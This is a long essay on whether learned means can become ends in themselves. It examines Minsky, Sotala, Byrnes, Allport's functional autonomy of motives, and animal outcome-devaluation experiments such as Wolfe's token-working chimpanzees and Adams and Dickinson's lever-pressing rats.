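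The two accounts make different predictions about what scolding teaches. If Minsky is right, a stranger's scolding should keep Carol away from that part of the garden but leave her happy to play with mud elsewhere, while her mother's scolding should put her off mud everywhere. A difference in the strength of the punishment alone would not obviously produce that pattern. Minsky knew of no brain research that had found his mechanism. He pointed to studies of separation, such as one in which infant rhesus monkeys parted from their mothers for six days still showed effects two years later. These studies show that attachment matters for development, but not that praise installs goals. He also conceded that the safeguard is imperfect, through an imaginary student who admits to enjoying compliments from people he doesn't respect.

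Minsky's account of conscience is more persuasive. An older child can imagine how her mother would react to a plan and feel proud or ashamed when nobody is watching. If she gains control of the process that raises and lowers her goals, she can praise and blame herself, and may eventually replace some of the values she took from her parents. The girl who learned not to lie would at first be honest to please an imagined parent. Later she might reject her parents' opinions on most things and still hold herself to honesty. The anxious agent can lose its fear of lying, but it has no way to decide whether it should.

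### Ideas that carry feeling

Minsky left open how a raised goal is matched to the situations in which it applies. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) offers an answer by defining values as concepts that group situations in which a person has previously received rewards, so that the person comes to value the concept, and whatever falls under it, for its own sake. Sotala wanted a definition of human values that an AI system could use to learn them, and thought the economist's notion of a preference was inadequate because it covers what people choose but not why. In his account, the person learns to associate a good or bad feeling with the concept, and this feeling is roughly how the brain stores its estimate of future reward.

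The girl's anxiety would then attach to her concept of deceiving people, which includes the broken vase, unfinished homework and anything else she comes to see as deception. If she sees the carefully chosen truth as deception, it will feel bad even though nobody ever punished her for it. Some evidence suggests that learning systems form such groupings. Researchers at DeepMind trained a program to play Atari games and found that, in Space Invaders, it represented some screens similarly when they looked different but had similar expected scores. Fear spreads by meaning as well as appearance. Sotala describes people who fear snakes, decline a trip to the zoo, and then grow anxious about any occasion when someone might invite them to one.

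Sotala applies the same idea to moral disgust. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most condemned it at once, and many then gave reasons that the story had already excluded, such as birth defects. This loosely resembles a devaluation test on a moral rule, since Haidt removed the usual harms and the disapproval remained. However, people may not believe that the siblings came to no harm, and the aversion may be partly inborn and may never have depended on those harms.

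The definition is less helpful on whether a value can outlive its reward. Sotala distinguishes intrinsic values, which would survive being cut off from the original reward, from instrumental values, which would not. But a learned feeling about a concept could be either kind, and the definition doesn't determine which. He acknowledges that the framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires.

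Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, gives a more detailed account in *Valence & Normativity* (2023). His central idea is *valence*, a single number the brain gives to whatever thought a person is having. If "I'm going to get up" has positive valence, the thought stays in mind and the person probably gets up. If it has negative valence, another thought replaces it, probably one about staying in bed. The valence of a thought is roughly the sum of the valences of the ideas in it, so someone who likes the idea of a sandwich also tends to like the idea of walking to a particular café to eat one.

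Valence has two sources. An innate drive may immediately make a thought good or bad, as when a hungry person starts eating. Otherwise, the brain uses a guess based on past experience. Byrnes ultimately traces all valence to innate drives, but his list of drives is far longer than the behaviourists'. It includes drives to be liked and admired, drives behind compassion and revenge, and probably hundreds of others. A thought alone can trigger a drive of this kind, so someone lying in bed may get a reward from realising that a friend admires her.

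Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from goals. Innate drives are small inherited circuits that produce a signal in certain conditions, and they contain no idea of debt, justice or honesty. Goals consist of concepts that a person has learned. Pleasure is distinct from both, a signal that helps to set valence but is not identical to it. A cold man will climb the stairs to get a sweater although he doesn't enjoy the climb, because the thought of the sweater has positive valence. Byrnes was less sure of this part of the theory, and gave about a 30% chance that he would come to think it importantly wrong.

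If this is right, Mill was wrong to say that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are one fact, and the girl's honesty does not have to be a way of avoiding anxiety. She can be moved by the idea of telling the truth, which has acquired positive valence of its own. Byrnes adds that most people also like the idea of *being* honest, so a plan that fits this picture of themselves becomes more attractive. This effect is usually small compared with the plan's other attractions. It has a much larger effect on what people say, because someone announcing her values is thinking about how she will come across. The girl may therefore sincerely say that she values honesty and still lie about the vase.

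Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a stored value fades once the reward stops. In Byrnes's theory, however, the brain's guess becomes the actual valence when no innate drive steps in, so the guess partly confirms itself. A liking for honesty might therefore last a long time, but it would not be permanent, since he thinks that even a fondly remembered massage becomes less motivating if a person recalls it too often. Some drive may also be supporting the goal unnoticed. If the girl's honesty depends on a wish for admiration, then admiration has replaced the earlier reward.

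### Robots that could feel ashamed

Writing out a theory of moral feeling in enough detail for a machine can show whether the theory leaves anything out. In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) proposed that robots could learn right and wrong from their own experience rather than from rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Their robot would begin with something like a body, internal variables that it must keep within bounds, and simulated hormones. States of this body would be good or bad for the robot, which would give it something to care about.

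They build its emotions from four quantities. Hope and fear are expectations of something good or bad, and relief and frustration follow when the expected thing fails to happen. The overall feeling is

V = hope − fear + relief − frustration

After an event, the new feeling is the value of what happened minus the value of what the robot expected. A robot that expects a scolding worth −5 and gets no reaction therefore feels 0 − (−5) = +5, which is relief. Shame is fear of a social punishment such as contempt, and pride is hope for a social reward such as praise. Neither requires the robot to have done anything, so it could feel ashamed of something it didn't do if it expected people to blame it.

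The robot would also learn by watching. If it sees one person hit another and hears the victim cry out, it lowers the value it gives to hitting, as though it had done the hitting itself. This works only if something makes another's cry of pain bad for the robot. A robot that enjoyed the sound would learn to value hitting more. The moral content comes from that first response to other people's feelings. Innate social drives play a similar role in Byrnes's account. Watching can also teach aggression. In an experiment that Balkenius and colleagues cite, children aged three to five who had seen an adult attack a doll, which didn't cry out, were more likely to attack it themselves.

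Balkenius and colleagues thought that even with all these feelings, the robot would need model-based control as well as reinforcement. It would remember pairs of actions and outcomes, which it could search in either direction. To bring about a particular outcome, such as the victim being safe, it could look for an action that has produced that outcome before. The robot would then have more than an inborn list and a learning rule. Their proposal is an outline, so it shows which parts a moral robot might need but cannot show that they would be enough.

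### Whether there are any goals to explain

A more radical behaviourist view is that if reinforcement explains everything an agent does, the agent may have no goals at all. It would then be a mistake to ask whether the girl values honesty as an end or as a means. This is a form of *eliminativism*, the view that some everyday mental terms refer to nothing real. The writer Scott Alexander explored it in a series of blog posts that began with *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011).

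The robot in the title is programmed to fire a laser whenever its camera gives the reading that blue things normally produce. Anyone watching would say that its goal is to rid the world of blue things, but that goal is the observer's summary of what the robot does and appears nowhere in its program. If someone fits a lens that makes yellow things look blue, the robot shoots yellow things and makes no attempt to correct itself.

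Alexander suspects that human preferences often work the same way. Someone may run from a burning building yet feel no urge to have his body frozen in the hope of later revival. One observer concludes that he fears death and must be fooling himself about the freezing, and another that he can't fear death very much. Alexander thinks both assume that a single attitude to death guides all his decisions about it. On his account, fire sets off one learned tendency and the distant prospect of old age sets off another, and "his preference about death" is someone's attempt to generalise over them. Similarly, the girl might be truthful with her father, evasive with her teacher and quite willing to cheat at cards, without having any underlying attitude to honesty.

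That warning is useful and probably describes a good deal of human behaviour, but it does not fit people who cope with situations they have never met. Minsky says that a person wants a situation when some active process in the mind works to reduce the differences between that situation and the present one. A hungry man with a can of soup sees that the can is shut, so he looks for an opener. If he can't find one, he may try a knife or knock on a neighbour's door. These actions are all meant to bring about the same result, and no list of past reinforcements would have picked out all of them in advance. Mill's virtuous woman does the same thing when the trains are cancelled and she borrows a car to keep a promise.

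An eliminativist can answer that the process Minsky describes is only machinery, shaped by past reward. That is true, but it explains what a goal consists of and does not show that goals don't exist. The blue-shooting robot lacks this machinery, as the lens shows. A robot that stored a picture of its intended result and compared it with the world could notice after the change that it was hitting the wrong things. Looking ahead helps even a very simple agent. Broekens and Verbeek's grid agent learned its tasks faster when it simulated its possible next steps before choosing than when it relied on past experience alone.

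So whether an agent has a goal depends partly on how it copes when its usual methods fail. If the girl is truthful only in situations where she used to be punished for lying, Alexander's description may be right. But if she works out how to correct a false impression that nobody has noticed, in circumstances unlike any in which she was punished, then she is trying to be honest. She may still be doing this as a means of avoiding shame, since people can plan ingeniously for means as well as for ends.

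## Everyday and clinical cases: Allport's functional autonomy of motives

Mill and the behaviourists explained adult goals by tracing them to early pleasures and pains. Gordon Allport accepted that adult goals have such a history, but he denied that the history sustains them. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, compared an adult motive to a grown tree, which its seed no longer feeds. He was arguing mainly against Sigmund Freud and the psychologist William McDougall, who each derived all human interests from a few inborn urges. McDougall, for example, thought that the bric-a-brac collector, the philanthropist and the mother of a large family all drew their energy from the parental instinct.

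### Woodworth's mechanisms and drives

Allport built on an idea from Robert Woodworth's *Dynamic Psychology* (1918). Woodworth used the example of a baseball pitcher to distinguish a *mechanism*, which explains how the pitcher aims and curves the ball, from a *drive*, which explains why he is pitching at all. He thought that a drive is itself a mechanism, one that is already active and is activating others. For example, a hunting dog that loses the trail searches until it finds it again, although it has no scent to react to. Woodworth's explanation was that the dog's mechanism for devouring prey is already active and keeps the search going.

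He then argued that almost any mechanism can do this, including learned ones. People start to move a heavy stone for some practical reason but soon treat the job as a contest with the stone. A man goes into business for the money and comes to care about the problems of the business. Woodworth denied that such interests come from a general curiosity, since people want a particular activity, such as chess or golf. Allport summarized this view as "mechanisms may become drives".

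Woodworth also believed that people are born with different gifts, and that a gift for music is also an interest in music. A teacher can get two children to start singing by appealing to their pride. The unmusical one soon drops out and makes fun of singing, while the musical one carries on without further prodding. If Woodworth was right, pride may only have introduced the musical child to something she was always going to enjoy. Singing would have gone from a means to an end only if her love of it grew out of the pride, and we can't tell from her later enthusiasm whether it did.

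### Sailors, workmen and mothers

Many of Allport's examples come from ordinary life. A man goes to sea to earn a living, grows rich as a banker, and longs for the sea more than ever. A student takes a course because it comes at a convenient hour and ends up absorbed in the subject for life. A miser, like Mill's, goes on hoarding after the need has passed.

The banker's wealth works roughly like a devaluation test, because he no longer needs a sailor's pay. But as a sailor he also had the company of the crew, foreign ports and the experience of being young and strong, and a behaviourist can say that one of these still attracts him. If the sea has a high stored value for him, that value could also persist because he is on land and not making the cold, dull voyages that might lower it.

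The workman is a better case. According to Allport, a good workman cannot do a slipshod job even when neither his security nor anyone's praise depends on it, and even when careful work puts him at a disadvantage because everyone else is building cheaply. His incentives, or at least the visible ones, now favour carelessness. A behaviourist could reply that perhaps a customer still admires his joints every few months, and that behaviour that has only been rewarded now and then is slow to die out, because a long stretch without reward is nothing new. Or perhaps he avoids careless work because it makes him uneasy, just as lying made the girl who broke the vase uneasy.

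Allport's longest example is a mother who did not want her child. At first she looks after him only because she fears the neighbours and the law, is in the habit of doing any job well, or dimly hopes he will support her in old age. With practice, caring for him becomes a joy. Years later he may be a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours may criticise her for indulging him, yet she remains devoted to him.

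This shows convincingly that a person's reasons for doing something can change completely. It is weaker evidence that her love depends on no reward, because the baby gives her new ones. It smiles at her and stops crying when she picks it up, which may matter to her more than the neighbours' opinions did. Her love may also come from an inborn tendency to care for infants that takes some weeks of contact to appear, in which case it did not grow out of the fear of gossip. Her love for the criminal son is harder for the behaviourist to explain, since most of the rewards have gone. But he may still be affectionate occasionally, and she would probably feel terrible if she abandoned him.

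### Unfinished tasks

Allport thought the evidence was clearer in experiments. He cites 1928 work by the psychologist Maria Ovsiankina, in which people returned to a task after an experimenter interrupted them, even against considerable opposition. In other experiments, people who had casually taken up trivial tasks were almost haunted by them until they finished. Allport concluded that completing the task had become a need with a force of its own, which could be explained without rivalry or self-assertion.

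These experiments count against the idea that every action serves hunger, sex or some other basic need. They are less useful for showing that a means can become an end. The volunteers may have wanted to look competent. Adults have also spent years at school and work being praised for finishing things and getting into trouble for leaving them undone, so a behaviourist can treat completion as a conditioned reinforcer that is still occasionally followed by a reward. The urge to finish also ends with the task, whereas the banker's longing for the sea has lasted for decades.

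A simpler example is the baby who keeps throwing a spoon on the floor. For Allport, each throw provides the stimulus for the next, so we need not look for an earlier motive. But in his description, a good-natured parent keeps picking the spoon up. The baby gets a clatter and an adult's attention every time, and these rewards may be what sustains the throwing. To find out, we would have to see what happens when nobody picks the spoon up.

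### Fears that outlast the danger

A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell stops doing so if food no longer follows. Yet a single accident, bereavement or battle can leave someone with a lifelong phobia. Allport took this contrast as evidence that some learned responses need no further reinforcement. He also pointed out that understanding a phobia often fails to cure it. In his memoir *The Locomotive God* (1927), W. E. Leonard traced his intense fear to a fright from a locomotive in early childhood, but he could not explain why the fear persisted. Allport inferred that phobias, tics and other neurotic symptoms have become independent systems of motivation.

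Behaviourists again explain the fear's persistence by avoidance. The dog can't avoid hearing the bell, so it learns that the food has stopped, but a person who fears locomotives can stay away from railways and never learn that they are safe. To learn that, the person would have to stand on a platform and come to no harm, and knowing where the fear came from is no substitute.

Allport recommends that drivers and pilots who have been in an accident drive or fly again at once, before the fear becomes fixed. If that works, the fear still depends on experience, since it fades when the person finds the danger gone. But he also cites a Harvard thesis by C. E. Smith, who found that a conditioned fear was harder to remove after twenty-four hours. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a delay without the cue should change nothing, so something else must have strengthened or protected the fear.

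Even a phobia that did not depend on avoidance would be an odd example of an acquired end, because people with phobias usually want to be rid of them. A phobia is better evidence that a learned aversion can persist than that someone can come to value a thing for itself.

### The rats that went on cleaning their ears

The most carefully controlled of Allport's cases is one W. C. Olson published in 1929. As Allport describes it, Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on the ears of rats, and the rats tried to remove it and clean themselves. He repeated this four days later. From then on the rats made significantly more cleaning movements than untreated rats. A month after the start, Olson examined their ears under a microscope and found no trace of irritation, yet the rats were still cleaning them very often. Allport adds that the experiment does not show whether the habit was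 permanent.

Olson knew what had started the behaviour because he had applied the irritant himself. He also had a comparison group and checked that the cause had gone. None of the everyday cases has all three. But a microscope shows only the condition of the skin, and an ear may itch without looking sore. Rats also groom themselves anyway, and scratching may be mildly pleasant even when nothing itches. Or a rat that cleans its ears at the first hint of a tickle may never learn that the tickle would have passed on its own.

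Even if none of these explanations is right and the cleaning had lost its original purpose, it could still be a habit, in the sense of a fixed response to a cue. To find out whether the rats had acquired a goal, Olson could have fitted them with collars that kept their paws from their ears and given them a lever that brushed their ears softly. A rat that wanted clean ears might learn to press the lever, while one with only a habit of moving its paws would have no reason to.

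Allport mentions other rats that ran a learned route when they were already full, or that kept taking a long path for a time after learning a shorter one. He also includes a mollusc that burrows with the tides and keeps the same rhythm for several days in a laboratory tank. Its behaviour outlasts its original stimulus, but it is hard to see what this has in common with a workman's pride in his work.

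### McDougall's objection and Allport's amendment

People's most practised skills are not their strongest motives, though they should be if practice turns means into motives. Someone who has tied her shoes every day since she was six has done it more than 12,000 times by the age of forty, yet she feels no urge to do it for its own sake. McDougall raised this objection against Woodworth, and Allport took it seriously. People walk, talk and dress for reasons that have nothing to do with the skills involved.

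McDougall had not always thought so. In a passage Woodworth quotes from the 1914 edition of his *Social Psychology*, he wrote that a habit becomes a more powerful source of impulse the more often a person repeats it. But by the time of *Can Sociology and Social Psychology Dispense with Instincts?*, he was calling motor habits "mere inert machinery" that an instinct must set going. Sentiments, such as love for a particular person, were not inert, but only because each had instincts built into it. He was not a behaviourist, and argued in *An Introduction to Social Psychology* that people strive for food, power or knowledge first, and that the pleasure they get on the way is incidental. He would have explained the workman's standards by an instinct still active in them, such as self-assertion.

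Allport conceded that Woodworth's formula was inadequate and amended it. He argued that only an incomplete skill drives action. A child learning to walk will walk for the sake of walking, and a new driver longs to master the car. Once the skill is automatic, people use it only for other purposes. Lasting interests keep their force because nobody ever completes them. A scholar never knows everything, and a craftsman's work is never perfect. Allport presented this as a correction of Woodworth, but Woodworth had already written that a mechanism acts as a drive only when it is reasonably effective and not yet entirely automatic.

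The amendment explains why we don't obsess over shoelaces, but it may also reduce very different motives to one. If incompleteness moves people, the scholar and the craftsman could share a single motive, a wish to finish things, and their work would be a means of satisfying it. Allport would then have replaced McDougall's short list of instincts with an even shorter one, even though he thought human motives were almost infinitely varied.

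He may be able to answer this objection, because incompleteness alone can't be the motive. Most people play the oboe badly or not at all, and this doesn't bother them. A violinist kept from her instrument for a month would probably not be satisfied with a half-finished crossword. So the violinist must already care about playing well before her shortcomings can bother her. On this reading, incompleteness determines when an interest is active but not what the interest is in, so the thesis doesn't reduce to a general drive to complete things. But the amendment then leaves the main question unanswered, which is how she came to care about the violin and whether she still gets some other reward from it.

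The amendment, that only unfinished skills and interests drive action, also leaves much of Allport's own evidence unexplained. The ear-cleaning rats were not trying to perfect their technique, a phobia involves nothing to complete, and the banker may have mastered everything a sailor needs to know.

### Bertocci's criticism and the division of 1961

The philosopher Peter Bertocci published a critique of Allport's theory in 1940, and Allport replied the same year. As textbooks usually report it, Bertocci's main worry was that the theory put no clear limit on which activities could become motives. If any activity can become a motive in its own right once a person has repeated it often enough, it is hard to see what prevents people from ending up with many unrelated urges. McDougall had made a different objection, that the most practised skills do not become drives.

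In *Pattern and Growth in Personality* (1961), Allport divided functional autonomy in two. *Perseverative* autonomy covers behaviour that repeats itself, such as routines, addictions, the baby's game with the spoon and the rats' cleaning. *Propriate* autonomy covers interests and values bound up with the self, such as the workman's standards and the mother's devotion. Allport called the self the "proprium", and the introduction *Gordon Allport* describes it as whatever a person experiences as essential, warm and central. People act from it when they do something that makes them think "that's really me".

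The division separates the molluscs from the craftsmen. It also partly answers Bertocci, because what a person makes part of the self limits which activities can become major motives. But it suggests another hidden reward that a behaviourist could point to. If careful work is part of how the workman sees himself, he may be working to feel proud of living up to that picture, or to avoid the shame of falling short. Byrnes's observation that people like the idea of *being* honest suggests the same thing. A motive tied to the self might therefore be independent of wages and praise but still depend on self-esteem.

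Allport's later definition does not exclude this. As quoted by Tarabay and Teunisse (2020), it counts an acquired motive as autonomous if its tensions "are not of the same kind" as those it developed from. That is a much weaker condition than needing no reward. Mowrer and Miller's learned fears seem to meet it, since fear is a different kind of tension from pain. So does the motive of the banker who first went to sea for food and now misses the companionship.

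### What a case history cannot exclude

Allport's most general argument was that motives are always contemporary, or in his phrase, "whatever drives, drives now". A forgotten hunger cannot move a banker forty years later unless something in him today carries its effect. This is a good argument against treating an adult's motives as if they were still an infant's, but a behaviourist can accept it, because a stored value is also something the agent has now, and so is the unease that keeps the workman careful. The two sides disagree about whether the present motive would survive if its present rewards disappeared.

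A case history is a poor way to find out whether a motive has become independent of reward. It usually shows only that the person carried on without one known reward, such as the sailor's pay. To establish independence, Allport would have to identify every reward the activity brought, including those the person never noticed, and show that all of them had gone. He thought his behaviourist critics relied on trivial principles. They suggested, for example, that a city man may want to go fishing because the weather resembles the weather on past trips. Allport replied that people seek out what suits their interests rather than waiting for the right weather. He was right, but people also actively seek rewards, so this doesn't show that their motives are independent of reward.

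A behaviourist who can always suggest another hidden reward risks explaining nothing. The suggestion is useful only if it names a particular reward and predicts that the behaviour will fade without it. If the workman depends on occasional praise, he should eventually grow careless in a job where nobody ever inspects his work. Allport's cases do not include such a comparison. He also selected cases in which the motive persisted. He describes the banker who longs for the sea, but not the many retired sailors who may never think of it again, so his examples cannot show how often a means becomes an end.

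## Animal experiments that take the reward away

Nobody could remove the banker's rewards one at a time to see whether he still longed for the sea. Experimenters can come much closer with a rat, because they arranged what it has eaten and where it has felt pain, and they can change one of these while leaving the rest alone.

### Fear of a white compartment

Neal Miller's 1948 experiment was the behaviourists' main evidence that a learned fear can drive new learning. He shocked rats in the white half of a box and let them escape into the black half. *Fear conditioning and extinction as a function of escape* recounts that the rats kept running after he stopped the shocks. He then changed the door between the halves so that it opened only when a rat turned a wheel, and the rats learned to turn it without further shocks. When he later disconnected the wheel and made a bar open the door, they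 stopped turning the wheel and learned to press the bar.

A habit of running could not have produced either skill. The rats dropped a method that had stopped working and found another with the same result, which is good evidence that getting out of the white compartment had become a goal. But it was probably still a means of avoiding shock. Although Miller had stopped the shocks, a rat that had felt them there had good reason to expect more, and by leaving promptly it missed the chance to find out that the floor was now harmless.

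Some of the fear in Miller's experiment may have been innate. *Fear conditioning and extinction as a function of escape* compared rats that escaped from white to black with rats that escaped from black to white. Once the shocks stopped, the white-to-black group took nearly twice as many trials to stop running. Rats tend to prefer dark places, so Miller's choice of colours may have made the fear seem more lasting than the shocks alone would have.

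Relief can also make a cue somewhat appealing. Rigoli describes experiments from 2014 in which animals preferred options that turned on a signal that no shock was coming. Telling the truth may have been this kind of signal for the girl who broke the vase. But nobody has established whether the animals want the signal itself or only the safety it indicates.

### Chimpanzees paid in poker chips

John Wolfe's 1936 study of chimpanzees is the classic animal example of working for money. According to Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular account, Wolfe taught six young chimpanzees at Yale to put white poker chips into a vending machine that gave one grape per chip. He then gave them a second machine that delivered a chip each time they lifted its heavy handle. They worked as readily for chips as for grapes, but would not work at all for brass slugs, which fitted the slot and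 bought nothing.

Two of the chimpanzees, Moos and Bimba, kept working even when they couldn't spend their chips until the next day. In one ten-minute session Moos lifted an eighteen-pound handle until he had 185 chips, brushing each one to the floor so that he could get on with the next. But he worked much less when he already had chips, which suggests he wasn't simply hoarding them. When Wolfe gave him 30 before he started, he lifted the handle only 13 times, whereas with none he almost always lifted it at least 100 times.

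Other details suggest that the chips were means. A third chimpanzee, Velt, stopped working if he had to hold the chips he had earned for an hour. When Wolfe introduced red chips that bought water, thirsty animals chose them over the ones that bought grapes. A yellow chip bought a ride back to the home cage. When the experimenter put a white rat beside Bula, a female who was buying grapes, she grabbed a yellow chip and ran for the door. The value of each chip depended on what the animals needed at the time. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite Wolfe among the evidence that chimpanzees respond similarly to a token and to the food it buys, as we would expect if they treat a token as a way to get food.

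Some writers took the chips as evidence of symbolic thought. In *Cumulative Record. Chapter 21*, Skinner recalls training a rat to do something similar in order to show that conditioning was enough to explain the behavior. The dispute doesn't much affect whether the chips were ends, because an animal could treat something as a means whether or not it understood it as a symbol.

The best candidate for a miser in the magazine Natural History is a capuchin monkey called Trader, who had learned at San Diego's zoo to swap straw for visitors' peanuts. A psychologist gave him chips of several colours to trade for different foods. Just after eating a lot of his favourite food, Trader would hand over green chips for bread that he refused to eat, and yellow chips for nothing. The magazine's explanation is that he enjoyed making a deal. He may have, but he also got attention from the man holding out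 his hand, which could itself have been a reward. He had also handed things over many times before, so habit might explain it just as well.

### Lever pressing after the food goes bad

Wolfe changed what the chips bought, but making the grapes worthless would have been more informative. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson did the equivalent with rats in 1981. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes their design. The rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind free. Adams and Dickinson then made some rats ill after they ate the kind of food they had earned, and others ill after they ate the free kind. Finally, they gave all the rats the lever again, without either food.

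Rats pressed the lever less if they had come to dislike the food it produced. Both groups had been ill and now avoided a food, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats must have remembered which food the lever produced and taken its new value into account, even though they had not earned that food since coming to dislike it. A stored value for pressing would not have changed, because the rats became ill when there was no lever to press.

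Adams reported in 1982 that this sensitivity can disappear with practice. Rats that had earned about 100 pellets pressed less after he spoiled the food, but rats that had earned about 500 pressed as much as rats whose food was still good. This is the usual evidence that overtraining turns an action into a habit. Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine found in 2004 that overtrained rats with damage to a brain region called the dorsolateral striatum still adjusted their pressing to the food's new value. Overtraining apparently hadn't erased the rats' knowledge of what pressing leads to, and in intact rats the habit overrode that knowledge.

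Cues matter as well as practice. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the cue was the lever sliding into the box. The researchers first weakened the link between pressing and food, then made the food sickening, and the rats pressed as before each time. The rats had carried their dislike of the food from the home cage to the test box. When offered the food there, they ate much less of it than rats for which it was still good.

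An overtrained rat that presses a lever for food it won't eat is probably acting out of habit, not because it has come to love pressing. If pressing were its goal, it should be willing to do something new to reach the lever, such as pushing open a flap. A rat with only a habit would press when the lever was in front of it but wouldn't go out of its way to get there. Adams's result is therefore much closer to Olson's ear-cleaning rats than to Allport's workman.

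### Full rats that had never eaten while full

A rat that presses to get food may still not know how much it wants the food. The rats in the first section that kept pressing on a full stomach come from work Bernard Balleine published in 1992. They pressed as often as hungry rats while the food was withheld, but Rigoli explains that they stopped after a few trials once pressing produced food again.

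Balleine also let rats eat the food when they were full, away from the lever, so they could learn what it was worth to them in that state. In a later test that supplied no food, these rats pressed less than rats without that experience. They weren't pressing just out of habit, because learning about the food alone was enough to change what they did.

This complicates the division between primary rewards and learned goals. Food is a primary reward, but the value a planning rat gave it came from past meals and was out of date. The planner in the first section's table used the food's current value and was always right. A real rat apparently uses a remembered value, which can be wrong in the same way as the stored value of a light.

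### Working for a cue whose food is spoiled

An early example of conditioned reinforcement is Skinner's 1934 observation, cited in *A-learning* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2020), that the noise of a food dispenser could strengthen lever pressing even when no food came out. To test whether such a cue still reinforces behavior when the animal no longer wants the food, an experimenter has to devalue the food before the animal has ever worked for the cue.

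Parkinson and colleagues did this in the 2005 experiment from the first section, using a visual cue and sugar dissolved in water. Burke and colleagues ran a similar test. Over two to three weeks, they repeatedly showed rats a thirty-second cue followed by three flavoured sugar pellets. They then let some of the rats eat the pellets in the home cage for ten minutes and immediately injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The other rats got the same injections and pellets, but on different days. After two or three rounds, the first group would no longer eat the pellets.

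For the test, the researchers took the food cup out of the box and offered the rats two levers or chains. One turned on the cue for a second, and the other turned on a control cue. In half-hour sessions, the rats worked more for the cue that had come with food (p = 0.043), and spoiling the food made no detectable difference (p above 0.6). But this part of the study used only eleven rats, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate drop in pressing. The result is therefore better evidence that some of the cue's value survived than that all of it did.

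Gerdjikov, Baker and Beninger (2010), in *Amphetamine-induced enhancement of responding for conditioned reward in rats*, ran a larger version of the test as part of a study of the stimulant amphetamine. They taught rats that food often came after the lights went off for three seconds, then spoiled the food for some of a group of 27. In the test, the rats pressed one lever, which switched the lights off, far more than another, which did nothing. Spoiling the food again had no statistically significant effect, though the result (p = 0.11) does not rule out a real one.

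Gerdjikov and colleagues also checked whether rats simply like the dark. Twelve rats that had experienced the blackout without food, and twelve that had received food without the blackout, showed no significant preference for the lever that turned off the lights. All the rats had first learned to press a lever for food in a different box, so some of the pressing may have been an old habit, but that doesn't explain why the rats that had experienced food and the blackout together preferred this lever.

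A more serious doubt arises because Burke and colleagues and Gerdjikov and colleagues both devalued the food by making the rats ill in the home cage. Amaya, Stott and Smith (2020), in *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner*, studied rats that approach and handle a lever because it signals food. They found that whether devaluing the food weakened this attraction depended on where they had done it. A rat that gets ill at home may still half expect good pellets in the laboratory, so its continued interest in the cue could be interest in food. Offering the pellets in the test box, as the lever-insertion researchers did, would help to rule this out.

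Even if the cue's value can survive the loss of the food's value, the rat might still be working for a pleasant feeling that the cue arouses, as Sidgwick's miser hoards gold for the pleasure of having it. Or the rat might not be aiming at anything. The cue could strengthen whatever the rat did just before it appeared, as food does in Skinner's account, without the rat thinking ahead to the cue. An experimenter could test this by devaluing the cue, for example by following it with a shock in another box. A rat that was pressing to see the cue should then press less at once, before seeing the cue again, whereas a rat should start out pressing as before if the cue had merely strengthened its pressing.

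Rigoli, who holds that a stored value can enter the reward function, says Parkinson's result proves that the cue had become valuable as such. That is reasonable if "valuable as such" means that the cue's value no longer depended on the food being good, but it would be too strong if it meant that the rat had come to represent the cue as an end in itself.

### When the cue works only as a pointer

Burke and colleagues also tried to create a cue that would remind rats of a particular food but have no general appeal of its own. They used an effect called *blocking*. If a light already predicts banana pellets, and the experimenter adds a tone to the light and gives the same pellets, rats learn little about the tone because it adds no information.

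The researchers used two lights. One predicted pellets of one flavour, say banana, and the other predicted a flavour the rats liked equally well, say grape. They then added a different sound to each light and gave banana pellets after both combinations. The sound added to the banana light was redundant. With the other sound, the rats expected grape and got banana, so the flavour was surprising but the food was no better or worse than expected. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the prediction error is about zero, so this sound should gain almost no stored value, though it could still become linked to the taste of banana.

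The rats worked as much for this sound as for a normally trained cue. There were only five rats, and the researchers did not spoil the banana pellets for them, so the experiment does not directly show that the sound would have lost its appeal. But it supports the team's conclusion that a reminder of a particular food is enough to make a rat work, and from the outside that pressing looks the same as pressing for a cue with value of its own. People who work for money could differ in the same way, and no one could tell from their hours.

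### Cues that follow other cues

Robert Rescorla's experiments, which he reviewed in a 1980 book, used a cue that was linked to food only through another cue. As Rigoli describes them, animals first learned that a visual cue came before food. Rescorla then played a tone before the visual cue, without giving food, until the animals responded to the tone as well. This is called *second-order conditioning*. He then devalued the food, for example by letting the animals eat their fill or by making them ill.

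The animals stopped responding to the visual cue, which had been paired directly with food, but continued to respond to the tone. This is surprising because the tone was connected with food only through the visual cue, so the response to the tone might be expected to disappear first. The finding makes sense if the animals had never learned to think of food when they heard the tone. The visual cue was already attractive during the second phase, and some of its attraction, or some of the response it produced, would have transferred directly to the tone, leaving the tone with a value that didn't depend on food.

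The same thing happens with fear. In a 1972 experiment by Ross Rizley and Rescorla, rats learned to fear a cue that came before a shock, and then a second cue that came before the first. The researchers then repeatedly presented the first cue without the shock until the rats stopped reacting to it, but the rats still feared the second. A fear can therefore outlive both the pain it came from and the intermediate fear through which it arose. Something like this may be behind the phobias of Allport's patients, who could describe how the phobias began but couldn't explain their strength.

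The result depends heavily on the order of training. *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex* used the same kind of chain but paired the two cues before either had anything to do with food, and then followed the second cue with food. Rats now responded to the first cue too, although it had never come before food or before anything they wanted at the time. After the food was made sickening, they responded less to the first cue.

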